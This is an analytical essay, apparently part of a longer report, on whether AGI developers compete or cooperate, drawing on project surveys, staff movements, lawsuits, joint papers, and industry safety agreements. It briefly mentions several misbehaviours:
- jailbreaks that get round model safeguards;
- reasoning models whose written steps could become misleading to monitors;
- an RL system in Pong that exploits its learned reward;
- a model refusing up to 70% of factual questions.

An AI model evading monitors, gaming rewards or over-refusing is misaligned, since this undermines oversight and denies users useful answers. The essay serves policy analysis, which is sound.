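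Without those four, seven ties remain. Three are past links or borrowed ideas, and the rest are Hutter's leave, Microsoft's investment and the two cases of joint work. Even the joint work is weak evidence against a race, because racing companies have selfish reasons to share safety research, and NNAISENSE's chief scientist reportedly founded the company to stop other companies from poaching his researchers.

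Ties among the largest projects do favour the collaborative reading. Among the six largest (Blue Brain, DeepMind, the Human Brain Project, OpenAI, Microsoft Research AI and Vicarious, a San Francisco company), three of the 15 possible pairs, or 20%, have ties. If only a large project can build AGI, these ties matter much more than the isolation of dozens of tiny projects. But only one of the three ties is joint work between separate organizations, and ties between large projects are easier to find because more people write about those projects.

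### Which projects have ties

Ties are more common among academic projects. Ten of the 15 academic projects have at least one listed tie, compared with five of the 39 at private corporations. Three of those five (OpenAI, SingularityNET and Soar) also have a nonprofit or university side. Of the 36 purely private projects, only NNAISENSE and HTM have a listed tie, and HTM's is that another project borrowed its ideas.

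The difference between old and new entries is even larger. Of the 33 projects carried over from the first survey, 18 have a listed tie, compared with only one of the 39 new projects, ANSNA, which came out of the NARS team. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that the newly identified projects tend to have fewer interconnections and that the field looks less extensively interconnected than it did in 2017.

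The search method probably explains part of this. Baum looked for projects in the AGI field's own journal, conference proceedings and technical surveys, whose authors tend to know and cite one another, so his search would mostly find members of that community. Searches of Crunchbase and GitHub find people outside it, such as a company founder who has never been to an AGI conference.

The 2020 survey's conclusion is therefore partly circular. It counts participation in the AGI Society and similar communities as a form of interconnection, but conference papers were one of the sources used to identify the projects.

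The new projects may also look isolated because many are very small, and a lone programmer with a GitHub page leaves few public traces. Some developers may have collaborators whom nobody has recorded. Others may work alone and ignore the rest of the field, so we shouldn't take their isolation as evidence that they compete.

### From ties to "not competing"

The 2020 survey draws its conclusion from these ties twice. In the main results, it says that the community is working together "at least in part". In the final chapter, it omits that qualification and says that the interconnections suggest "a community working together towards a common goal" whose members are "not competing against each other".

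The second version relies on two assumptions that the data don't support. The first is that a tie means the projects are doing something together, which is true of only a few of the 11. The second is that projects doing something together aren't competing, but rivals can cooperate on safety.

In its summary of the 2017 survey, GCRI concludes more modestly that the ties are one reason to think projects could be brought to cooperate on safety. Fitzgerald and colleagues say much the same in their online summary. The evidence supports this conclusion better. A researcher who has worked at two projects knows whom to call at each, which would help if the two wanted to agree on a precaution. The surveys provide little evidence about whether they would want to.

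### Wider searching and real change

The 2020 survey searched more widely than the 2017 survey, finding 72 projects rather than 45. The wider search explains most of the field's apparent rapid shift toward commercial and secretive work. To separate its effect from real change, Fitzgerald and colleagues recoded the original 45 projects by their own rules and identified which of their newly found projects were already active in 2017. That gave them 70 projects for 2017 to compare with the 72 for 2020.

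| | Original 45 | All 70 known to be active in 2017 | 72 active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a private corporation | 11 (24%) | 32 (46%) | 39 (54%) |
| At an academic institution | 20 (44%) | 21 (30%) | 15 (21%) |
| Code openly available | 25 (56%) | 32 (46%) | 33 (46%) |
| Small | 13 (29%) | 28 (40%) | 30 (42%) |
| Humanitarian goals | 19 (42%) | 33 (47%) | 38 (53%) |

The figures in the first two columns differ because of wider searching, and those in the last two differ because of changes over three years.

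The share of projects with open code fell by ten percentage points because the search found 25 projects that the first survey had missed, and only seven of them had open code. The share then remained stable. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that the newly found companies' closed code could indicate a more competitive field. If so, the field was already that competitive in 2017, when the first survey described most projects as open.

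Some projects became more open over time and others less. Cyc, a Texas company that has been building a store of common-sense knowledge since 1984, offered an open version of its software from 2001 to 2017 and then began to require a licence. NNAISENSE became more open by releasing code.

Private companies' measured share of projects rose by 21 percentage points because of better searching and by about 8 points because of real change between 2017 and 2020. The number of academic projects fell from 21 to 15, mainly because their leaders left for other work in AI or retired. The field was therefore moving slowly toward private companies, which have the fewest listed ties.

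Open code is a rough guide to collaboration. A project counts as open if it has published any code related to its AGI work, so both DeepMind and OpenAI qualify. A company can therefore qualify by publishing an old system while keeping its best one secret. Even real openness can make a race closer, as Bostrom argued.

### Goals, size and the race model

Fitzgerald and colleagues chose some of the attributes they surveyed with *Racing to the precipice* in mind. That paper's model depends on enmity and capability, which the surveys did not record, so stated goals and project size had to serve as proxies.

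In theory, projects that share a goal should care less about which of them achieves it. In 2020, 38 projects stated humanitarian goals, such as curing disease or ending poverty, and 26 stated "intellectualist" goals, meaning the advance of knowledge, though a project could state several goals. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no stated goal for 18 projects. They saw a modest consensus on humanitarian goals, especially among the larger projects, and thought it might reduce the desire to compete.

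This is a weak measure of hostility. Two companies can both want to benefit humanity while each is convinced that the other would do it badly. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that projects' goals may also differ, since one may understand the benefit as prosperity and another as freedom.

The surveys also took the projects' statements at face value. Only three projects stated profit as a goal, although 45 belonged to for-profit corporations. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that some projects may present themselves as responsible while pursuing selfish aims. GoodAI's website, for example, gives its goal as developing safe general AI "as fast as possible" and also says that building AGI "is not a race". We can't tell from either statement whether GoodAI would skip a test if a competitor were about to finish first.

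The data on size are more reliable, and they show a much less even spread than the model assumes for capability. Fitzgerald and colleagues classed 30 projects as small, 23 as small-medium, 13 as medium, two as medium-large and four as large. The largest had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. If size were a good measure of capability, most of the 72 projects would not count as competitors in the model.

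The size categories can't show how far apart the leading projects are, which is what we would most like to know. The top category starts at about 50 staff and has no upper limit. It groups DeepMind and OpenAI with two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne that were hardly competing with them. Fitzgerald and colleagues add that capability also depends on talent, money, computing power and whether a project's technical approach works. They left capability to later research because public statements were a poor way to judge it.

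### Safety and government involvement

The survey found 18 projects active on safety, 12 that acknowledged the issue but had no dedicated effort, and four that dismissed it. It found no position for the other 38. Fitzgerald and colleagues see this as some support for the assumption that AGI developers would proceed with too little regard for safety.

This neglect of safety is only weak evidence of a race. A racing project gives up precautions it would otherwise have taken, and many of these projects may never have considered any. If competition were the main reason for the neglect, we would expect universities to do better than companies. But five of the 13 purely academic projects (38%) showed some engagement with safety, compared with 19 of the 42 purely corporate ones (45%). The difference is small, but it is in the opposite direction. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe the academic projects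 as pursuing AGI largely for its intellectual interest, which can lead researchers to neglect safety even when they have no rivals.

The standard for being "active" was also low. Cyc met it because a partner company promised on its website detailed justifications for the system's conclusions. Such justifications may be useful to customers, but they are far from a programme for controlling AGI.

The survey's evidence counts against a race between states, at least in 2020. Nine projects had military connections, mostly through funding for basic research. Of the nine projects with a presence in China, six also had one in the United States. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no sign of a military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but they note that a serious military programme might well be secret, so its absence from websites and journals is only mild evidence that none existed.

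### What the lists leave out

The surveys count every project once, so a statement such as "most projects have no listed tie" mostly describes small groups, some of them hobbies that take up less than one person's working week. It would be true whether the few largest companies were merging or competing as hard as they could.

Hidden projects may also bias the results. Fitzgerald and colleagues found six projects that had been active in 2017 but became publicly visible only later, and they estimated that a similar number might be hidden in 2020. Some may not have made a website yet. Others may have kept quiet deliberately to protect their work, and a census of public information will miss these secretive projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues probably missed other projects too, particularly in China and Russia, because they searched only in English.

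The decision to exclude most deep-learning work has aged worst. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out Google Brain, one of Google's main AI research groups, because it focused on narrow AI, although it had done some AGI work with DeepMind. They searched carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon and Apple and found none, but Alibaba is now on Aguirre's list of companies that intend to build AGI. They warned that the field would look substantially different if deep learning could lead to AGI. Experts disagreed about that in 2020, but the companies that now lead the field are relying on deep learning to build AGI.

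Much of the coding also depended on judgment. For projects that appeared in both surveys, 46 data points changed. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute 22 of the changes to the projects themselves, 18 to new coding rules and six to corrections of earlier mistakes. They invite readers to check the data and interpret it themselves, and they recommend interviews with people in the field. Interviews could also reveal what public documents rarely do, such as whether two teams with a shared founder still communicate.

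Later lists are hard to compare with the surveys. *AGI Projects Survey* (2025), an informal web page, describes "emerging" projects as of July 2025 under headings such as focus, openness and current status. Its first two entries are Hyperon, the new version of OpenCog, and SingularityNET. Goertzel was already leading both OpenCog and SingularityNET in 2020, so listing them together adds no evidence about whether independent groups work together.

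## Shared staff and movement between projects

A researcher may appear at two AGI projects because one lent her to the other, which suggests cooperation, or because she left one for the other, which may suggest competition. The 2020 survey counted shared researchers and founders as interconnections in either case.

### Founders and the employers they left

DeepMind has roots in academic work on AGI. Shane Legg, one of its three founders, had been a doctoral student of Marcus Hutter, the theorist behind AIXI. In 2007 Legg and Hutter published a definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) includes it among the influential research definitions. Hutter later took leave to work at DeepMind.

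The frontier developers are connected mainly by people leaving one to start another. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to DeepMind, as their emails about rivals show. Fletcher and Khan trace Anthropic to a group that left OpenAI over safety, and one of Anthropic's founders, Ben Mann, had been an engineer at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, started xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. So three of the nine companies on Aguirre's list have founders who came from OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, has since founded another company, Thinking Machines Lab.

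Fletcher and Khan call this an "insular development ecosystem". It would look densely interconnected in a survey of shared origins, and the founders probably share habits and friendships that would make it easier to agree on a safety standard. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because of an important disagreement.

A split of this kind increases the risk in the Armstrong model, partly because it adds a team. The new team's founders know their old employer's methods, so the gap between the two teams is likely to be small. If the founders think their old employer is reckless, enmity is high. A smaller gap and more enmity leave the leader less room to take precautions. However, the model leaves out the possibility that founders who left over safety will take more precautions than their incentives require.

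Many researchers have also left Google to start companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind in 2024 to start Reflection AI. David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to launch Discovery Loop.

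Some new laboratories don't compete directly with the ones their founders left. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, left in November 2025 because he thought that Meta and its competitors would reach a dead end with large language models. His Paris company, AMI Labs, works on models of the physical world and doesn't expect to sell a product for about five years. It competes with Meta for researchers and investors, but it isn't really trying to release products before Meta does.

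### Where the staff go

Two firms have measured movement between the frontier developers. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital investor, used public LinkedIn profiles to measure how many employees remained at a company two years after joining. These employees had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Zeki Data, a British firm whose figures Nolan published, used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies.

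| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires for each departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

The ratios in the last column make fast-growing companies look better at keeping staff. If two companies start the year at the same size and each loses 10 people, their staff were equally likely to leave, but if one hires 20 people and the other hires 160, their ratios are 2 and 16. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year, compared with 27% at DeepMind. DeepMind's figure is also more recent than the others. The decline in DeepMind's own ratio, from about 12 hires for each departure in the second quarter of 2023, is easier to interpret than the differences between companies.

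Both datasets show people moving toward Anthropic. SignalFire estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the other way. It didn't publish the number of moves behind these ratios, and it's unclear whether it adjusted them for company size. If 80 engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic and 10 went the other way, but OpenAI had four times as many engineers, each OpenAI engineer would have been only twice as likely to move.

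Zeki's figures for DeepMind are more informative because they show where people went. Of the researchers and engineers who left in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three direct competitors (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI). In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a leader of DeepMind's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him.

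Hiring data make frontier developers look less like a closed group. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, ranked the employers that Anthropic and OpenAI recruit from. Google and Meta came first and second for both, followed mostly by large technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and the payments company Stripe. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on the other's list. Movement between the two could be lopsided and still make up a small share of hiring at either.

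Frequent movement between firms is also normal for AI workers outside AGI research. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million employment records to map moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. The ten most central firms in the American network in 2022 included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors, alongside Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. A data scientist's move between Walmart and Google does not show that the two firms are collaborating, or that Walmart is racing to build AGI.

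Li and colleagues also provide some evidence about whether an early lead lasts. They found that hiring was becoming more concentrated, with the top tenth of recruiting firms making 73% of AI hires in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. Firms that had hired more AI workers in the past attracted slightly more than their proportional share of new ones. For the United States, they estimate that a firm with twice the past AI hiring of another would attract about 2.06 times as many new AI workers.

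Yet the firms at the centre changed often. On average, 73% of the most central tenth of American firms kept that status from one year to the next, compared with 91% in the network of other workers. If the same is true of frontier developers, a lead in talent is hard to keep, which weakens the case for a lasting prize. The records end in 2022, so they can't confirm this, but DeepMind's loss of staff since then fits the pattern.

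### The hiring contest

In the summer of 2025, Meta began recruiting for a new unit, Superintelligence Labs. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made offers personally to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to the news site OODA Loop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wouldn't match Meta's highest offers because this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached.

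The campaign brought people to Meta, but others left. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported SignalFire's estimate that two engineers had joined Meta over the previous year for each one who left. SignalFire (2026) found that human resources and recruiting made up 9.2% of the staff at six frontier laboratories, a higher share than at the large technology companies, and attributed this partly to aggressive poaching.

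Large companies have also hired a start-up's core staff all at once. In a hire-and-license deal, the buyer recruits the founders and key engineers and pays to license the technology, while the start-up continues without them. Google did this with Character.AI, a chatbot company, in 2024 and with Windsurf, which makes coding software, in 2025. The Pragmatic Engineer lists Windsurf among DeepMind's main sources of recruits.

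These deals partly resemble mergers, which in the Armstrong model make everyone safer by removing a team. But the start-ups were not close to the leading projects, so the deals did little to reduce the number of serious contenders. The people hired through them also didn't always stay. Shazeer left Google to co-found Character.AI, returned through the 2024 deal, and joined OpenAI less than two years later.

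Employers have tried to slow such moves by contract. Fortune (2025) reported that companies competing for elite AI researchers were using very high pay and strict non-competes, which bar an employee from joining a competitor for a set time. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce non-competes. Courts in London, where DeepMind has its headquarters, will enforce reasonable ones, and some DeepMind staff reportedly faced waits of up to a year.

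A researcher under a non-compete of that length can still move to a competitor, but her knowledge of unpublished methods will be a year old when she arrives. The clause may also account for some of DeepMind's high retention in SignalFire's data, since leaving is less attractive when the next job can't start for a year. Non-competes are better evidence of relations between companies than resignations are, because the employer chooses to impose them, while an employee can resign against her employer's wishes.

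### xAI's lawsuits

xAI went to court over its departing staff. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had intended to join OpenAI. It said that Li had admitted in writing to stealing secrets about its chatbot, Grok, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

A month later xAI sued OpenAI too. It alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight xAI employees in a "hiring spree" to get xAI's source code and other confidential information, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) reported.

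Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets case against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and had shown only that eight employees left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). In comments published by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, litigator Sarah Tishler explained that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets.

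In June Lin dismissed the revised case for good because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Her reasoning matters for the whole industry because she held that asking a new hire about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported.

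xAI has appealed. In its opening brief to the Ninth Circuit in August 2026, it argued that Lin had set an impossibly high bar for such claims, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

Lin ruled on xAI's allegations without a trial of the facts, so her decision doesn't establish that no know-how reached OpenAI. The suit still suggests rivalry even though xAI lost, because a company that saw another as a partner in a common project would be unlikely to sue it, whatever the merits of the case. But Musk's long personal dispute with OpenAI makes this pair an extreme example, and one lawsuit between them doesn't show how OpenAI gets on with DeepMind.

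### How know-how moves with people

Economists have long suspected that job-hopping helped Silicon Valley by spreading ideas. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) tested part of this in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*. They found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California.

Other Californian computer clusters had job-changing rates similar to Silicon Valley's, which suggests that the state's refusal to enforce non-competes plays some role. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans, so the law can't be the whole explanation. Fallick and colleagues think changing jobs is especially valuable in an industry where new ideas soon make one firm's approach better than another's.

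Fallick and colleagues measured job changes and inferred the effects on knowledge from the results. When staff can leave freely, talent moves toward the firms with the best innovations. But they point out that each firm then has less reason to invest in new knowledge, because it will lose some of the benefit when its employees go. Neither effect requires firms to cooperate, since a company can lose its methods to a competitor through resignations even if it does everything the law allows to prevent it.

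Later work on AI has the same difficulty with ties. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) links two American firms if one has hired at least one AI worker from the other in the past five years. This is a sensible way to map where knowledge could travel, but it doesn't show which firms are on friendly terms, since it would link rivals such as OpenAI and xAI.

Engineers can also pass on know-how without changing jobs. In *Cooperation Between Competing Firms*, von Hippel (1986) described how process engineers at rival American steel mills regularly gave each other proprietary information. An engineer with a problem would ask a counterpart at another firm, who expected a favour in return later. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) asked whether engineers were willing to reveal such know-how to a competitor's employees and found that the answer was "quite uniformly yes" in at least one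 industry.

Von Hippel analysed this trade as a prisoner's dilemma, and an example with invented numbers shows when trading benefits a firm. Two firms each have their own secret method, which is worth 10 to a firm if the other doesn't have it. If both firms have a method, it is worth less to each because it no longer gives either an advantage over the other. The table shows what one of the firms ends up with.

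| | Each method worth 7 to each firm once shared | Each method worth 2 to each firm once shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms tell | 14 | 4 |
| Neither tells | 10 | 10 |
| Only the rival tells | 17 | 12 |
| Only this firm tells | 7 | 2 |

In the middle column, both firms do better by trading methods than by keeping them secret. Each is tempted to take the rival's method and give nothing back, but an engineer who did that would get no help next time. In the last column, a method is valuable mostly because the rival doesn't have it, so trading leaves both firms worse off even if each can trust the other to reciprocate.

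Ordinary engineering tips in AI probably belong in the middle column. A firm that shares a fix for a common software fault saves a rival some time but loses little of its lead. An unreleased method for training a stronger model belongs in the last column, at least for a company that thinks being first matters. Friendly talk between engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore be compatible with a race, as long as they didn't share their most valuable knowledge. If their employers knowingly let them share that too, it would be strong evidence against a race.

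### Telling a loan from a loss

To interpret a move between two projects, it helps to know whether the first employer agreed to it. Both employers must consent to a joint appointment and accept that the researcher will carry ideas between them. In a secondment, one organization lends an employee to another and expects her back. Hutter's leave at DeepMind was broadly similar, but it linked a company to an academic project that had little to lose commercially. The same arrangement between OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be much stronger evidence of collaboration, especially if it covered work on capabilities.

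Shazeer and Jumper, by contrast, left Google for competitors. The datasets can't separate the two kinds of move, because a LinkedIn profile records an employer and dates, and a secondment with no return could look much like a resignation. But the contest for staff, the non-competes and xAI's lawsuits all suggest competition, since in each case a company was trying to take people from a rival or keep a rival from getting them.

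Bidding for staff is good evidence of rivalry but weaker evidence of a race, because football clubs and law firms also bid for each other's best people. Evidence that employers or researchers cared about who reaches AGI first would count for more. Current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan several reasons for the recent departures, including cash offers, low morale, shares in competitors that had yet to go public, and frustration over where Google stood in "the AI race". Only the last reason concerns being first, and it could refer to competition for chatbot subscribers.

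Rivals would accept loans of safety staff more easily than loans of the people who train their models. A researcher who spent six months testing a competitor's safeguards would learn a good deal about its precautions, and she could be kept away from its training methods. As with shared safety research, though, two companies might agree to such an exchange while still racing each other.

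## Joint research, agreements and ownership ties between projects

Joint research is better evidence of collaboration than most movement of staff between companies, because both companies must agree to it. Pooling unpublished methods for training more capable models would be stronger evidence than publishing a safety technique together, because the companies would give up much more of their competitive advantage.

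### The 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind

The joint research that the 2020 survey credited to OpenAI and DeepMind dates from 2017. Three researchers from OpenAI (Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) and three from DeepMind (Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg) wrote a paper on teaching AI systems what people want. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) described the paper as the first result of an ongoing collaboration on technical safety and argued that such research should be open so that good practices spread widely.

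*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) deals with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down a suitable reward, so the paper had the system learn one from human judgments. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network called a reward predictor learned from these choices to score clips, and the system learned to earn high scores.

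The predictor turns two scores into a probability that a person will prefer clip 1:

probability = exp(score 1) ÷ (exp(score 1) + exp(score 2)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took roughly an hour of a person's time. The method failed on a couple of Atari games, including Breakout. In Pong, when people stopped giving feedback too early, the system learned to hit the ball back and forth forever instead of trying to win the point.

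OpenAI and DeepMind published the algorithm, which made it available to everyone, and neither company had to open the rest of its research to the other. The technique, later known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, became very valuable when developers used it to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. Calling a project safety research therefore doesn't tell us whether it will make AI more capable or more profitable. The two companies probably didn't foresee the technique's value in 2017, and we can't assume that they would have shared the method if they had.

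The collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind also connected a few individual researchers. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) credits DeepMind's safety team rather than the company as a whole. Three of the six authors (Amodei, Brown and Leike) later worked at Anthropic.

### The Foresight Institute meetings

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, brought some of the same people together at its annual strategy meetings on AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues on the 2018 meeting, lists 51 participants. Eight worked for AI developers, two each from OpenAI, DeepMind, GoodAI and Google Brain, where Tom Brown worked by then. Most of the rest came from think tanks, universities and charities. They included Seth Baum, who did the first survey of AGI projects, and Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman,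 who co-wrote *Racing to the precipice*.

The white paper recommends starting with concrete, low-stakes issues to set a precedent for harder cooperation later. It also suggests that companies use joint research and public statements to signal that they are willing to cooperate.

The 2019 meeting in San Francisco drew staff from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain and Vicarious. A report by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, also titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, summarizes the sessions without attributing remarks, because the participants met under the Chatham House Rule. The rule lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Such meetings are weak evidence that companies aren't racing, since sending two people costs a company almost nothing.

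### The Frontier Model Forum

Cooperation between frontier developers became more formal in July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. They promised to share best practices with each other, lawmakers and researchers, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists only these six as members. So four of the nine companies that Aguirre identified as intending to build AGI or superintelligence were members, either directly or through a parent company. The other five, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and the three Chinese developers, were not.

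In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement on sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out what it covers:

- flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards
- threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help make biological weapons, hack into computer systems or act autonomously

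Sharing is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged information of the kinds covered, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, under arrangements that protect their intellectual property. It doesn't give the number of exchanges or name the companies that made them. Felstead also found very few public details about how the sharing works.

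A company loses little by warning a competitor about a jailbreak. The same trick may work on several companies' models, and a disaster caused by one company's model could bring regulation on all of them. Warnings about dangerous capabilities are more sensitive, because they also reveal how far the company has advanced. In the Armstrong model, learning about rivals' capabilities can make teams more or less careful, depending on enmity and on how much skill matters. The Forum's members limit this effect by sharing information only about serious dangers, and telling a rival what a model can do reveals much less than explaining how to train it.

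The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 24 issue briefs, technical reports and research updates from October 2023 to July 2026. They cover subjects such as security, thresholds for action, and testing for biological and cyber risks. None of the titles suggests advice on making models more capable.

One February 2026 brief concerns adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a competitor's outputs against the competitor's wishes. The members share an interest in stopping their capabilities from spreading this way. Another, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), warns against treating its three subjects as one. For example, a company could tell its rivals about an accident without telling the government.

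The Forum intends to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. If xAI took part while still suing OpenAI, that would be a good example of hostile companies cooperating on safety.

### Testing each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety evaluations on the other's models. Each gave the other access and relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Neither shared its models' weights (the numbers that training produces) or its training methods.

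Both companies' models had mixed results. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own Claude models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which reduced their false statements but made them less useful.

Each company let a direct competitor look for faults in its products and publish what it found, which is a concession and more than the Forum's members are known to do. But Felstead points out that the tests covered only publicly released models. Either company could have paid for access to those anyway, and a fault found after release may already have done harm. Testing an unreleased model would be more useful for safety, but it would also show a competitor what was coming.

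Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations also wrote a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, in July 2025. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or another program can check these steps for signs of bad behaviour. Some ways of training or designing models could make the steps misleading or remove them. The paper urges developers to measure how well they can monitor this reasoning and to consider the results when deciding how to train a model.

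A company that followed this advice might have to give up a more capable model because it didn't reason in words. An agreement among the leading companies to forgo such designs would be fairly strong evidence of collaboration. The paper only makes recommendations, though, and researchers could sign it without committing their employers to anything.

A September 2026 paper on the prospect of an intelligence explosion lists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic among its authors, along with the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Senior people at rival companies can agree about a danger while their engineers continue to compete.

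### Common standards and the White House accord

Companies also share some technical standards that have little to do with safety. In 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. The protocol makes all three companies' products more useful without revealing how they train their models.

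OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since begun planning a body to set safety standards. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for coordination in September 2026. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight.

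*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies based their plan on FINRA, the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still unclear in September. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration.

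李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, relays The Information's reporting. It attributes the failure of the federal plan to opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia, and names Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, as a possible scientific adviser to the new body. The body would probably not evaluate Meta or many developers of open-weight models at first.

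Some competitors suspect the leaders' motives. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, argued that calls for stricter safety could help the leading laboratories keep their lead by letting them write everyone else's rules, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). If he is right, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind could cooperate on a standard that disadvantages their competitors. The same standard could also make the three companies safer, so their motives are hard to infer from the standard alone.

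A wider group signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which supplies the others with chips. In the accord, which is just 308 words long, each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside evaluator and give a board committee oversight of the results.

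A company could keep all of these promises without speaking to another. The only joint commitment is to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord is not legally binding, carries no penalties and doesn't say who the auditors will be. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to police itself* (2026).

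Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that neither new laws nor real enforcement had followed by early December. Companies racing each other could easily have signed such a document, so the signatures are weak evidence of collaboration. Minutes of the regular meetings would be more useful, especially if they showed a company delaying a release because of an agreement made there.

### Owning a share of a rival

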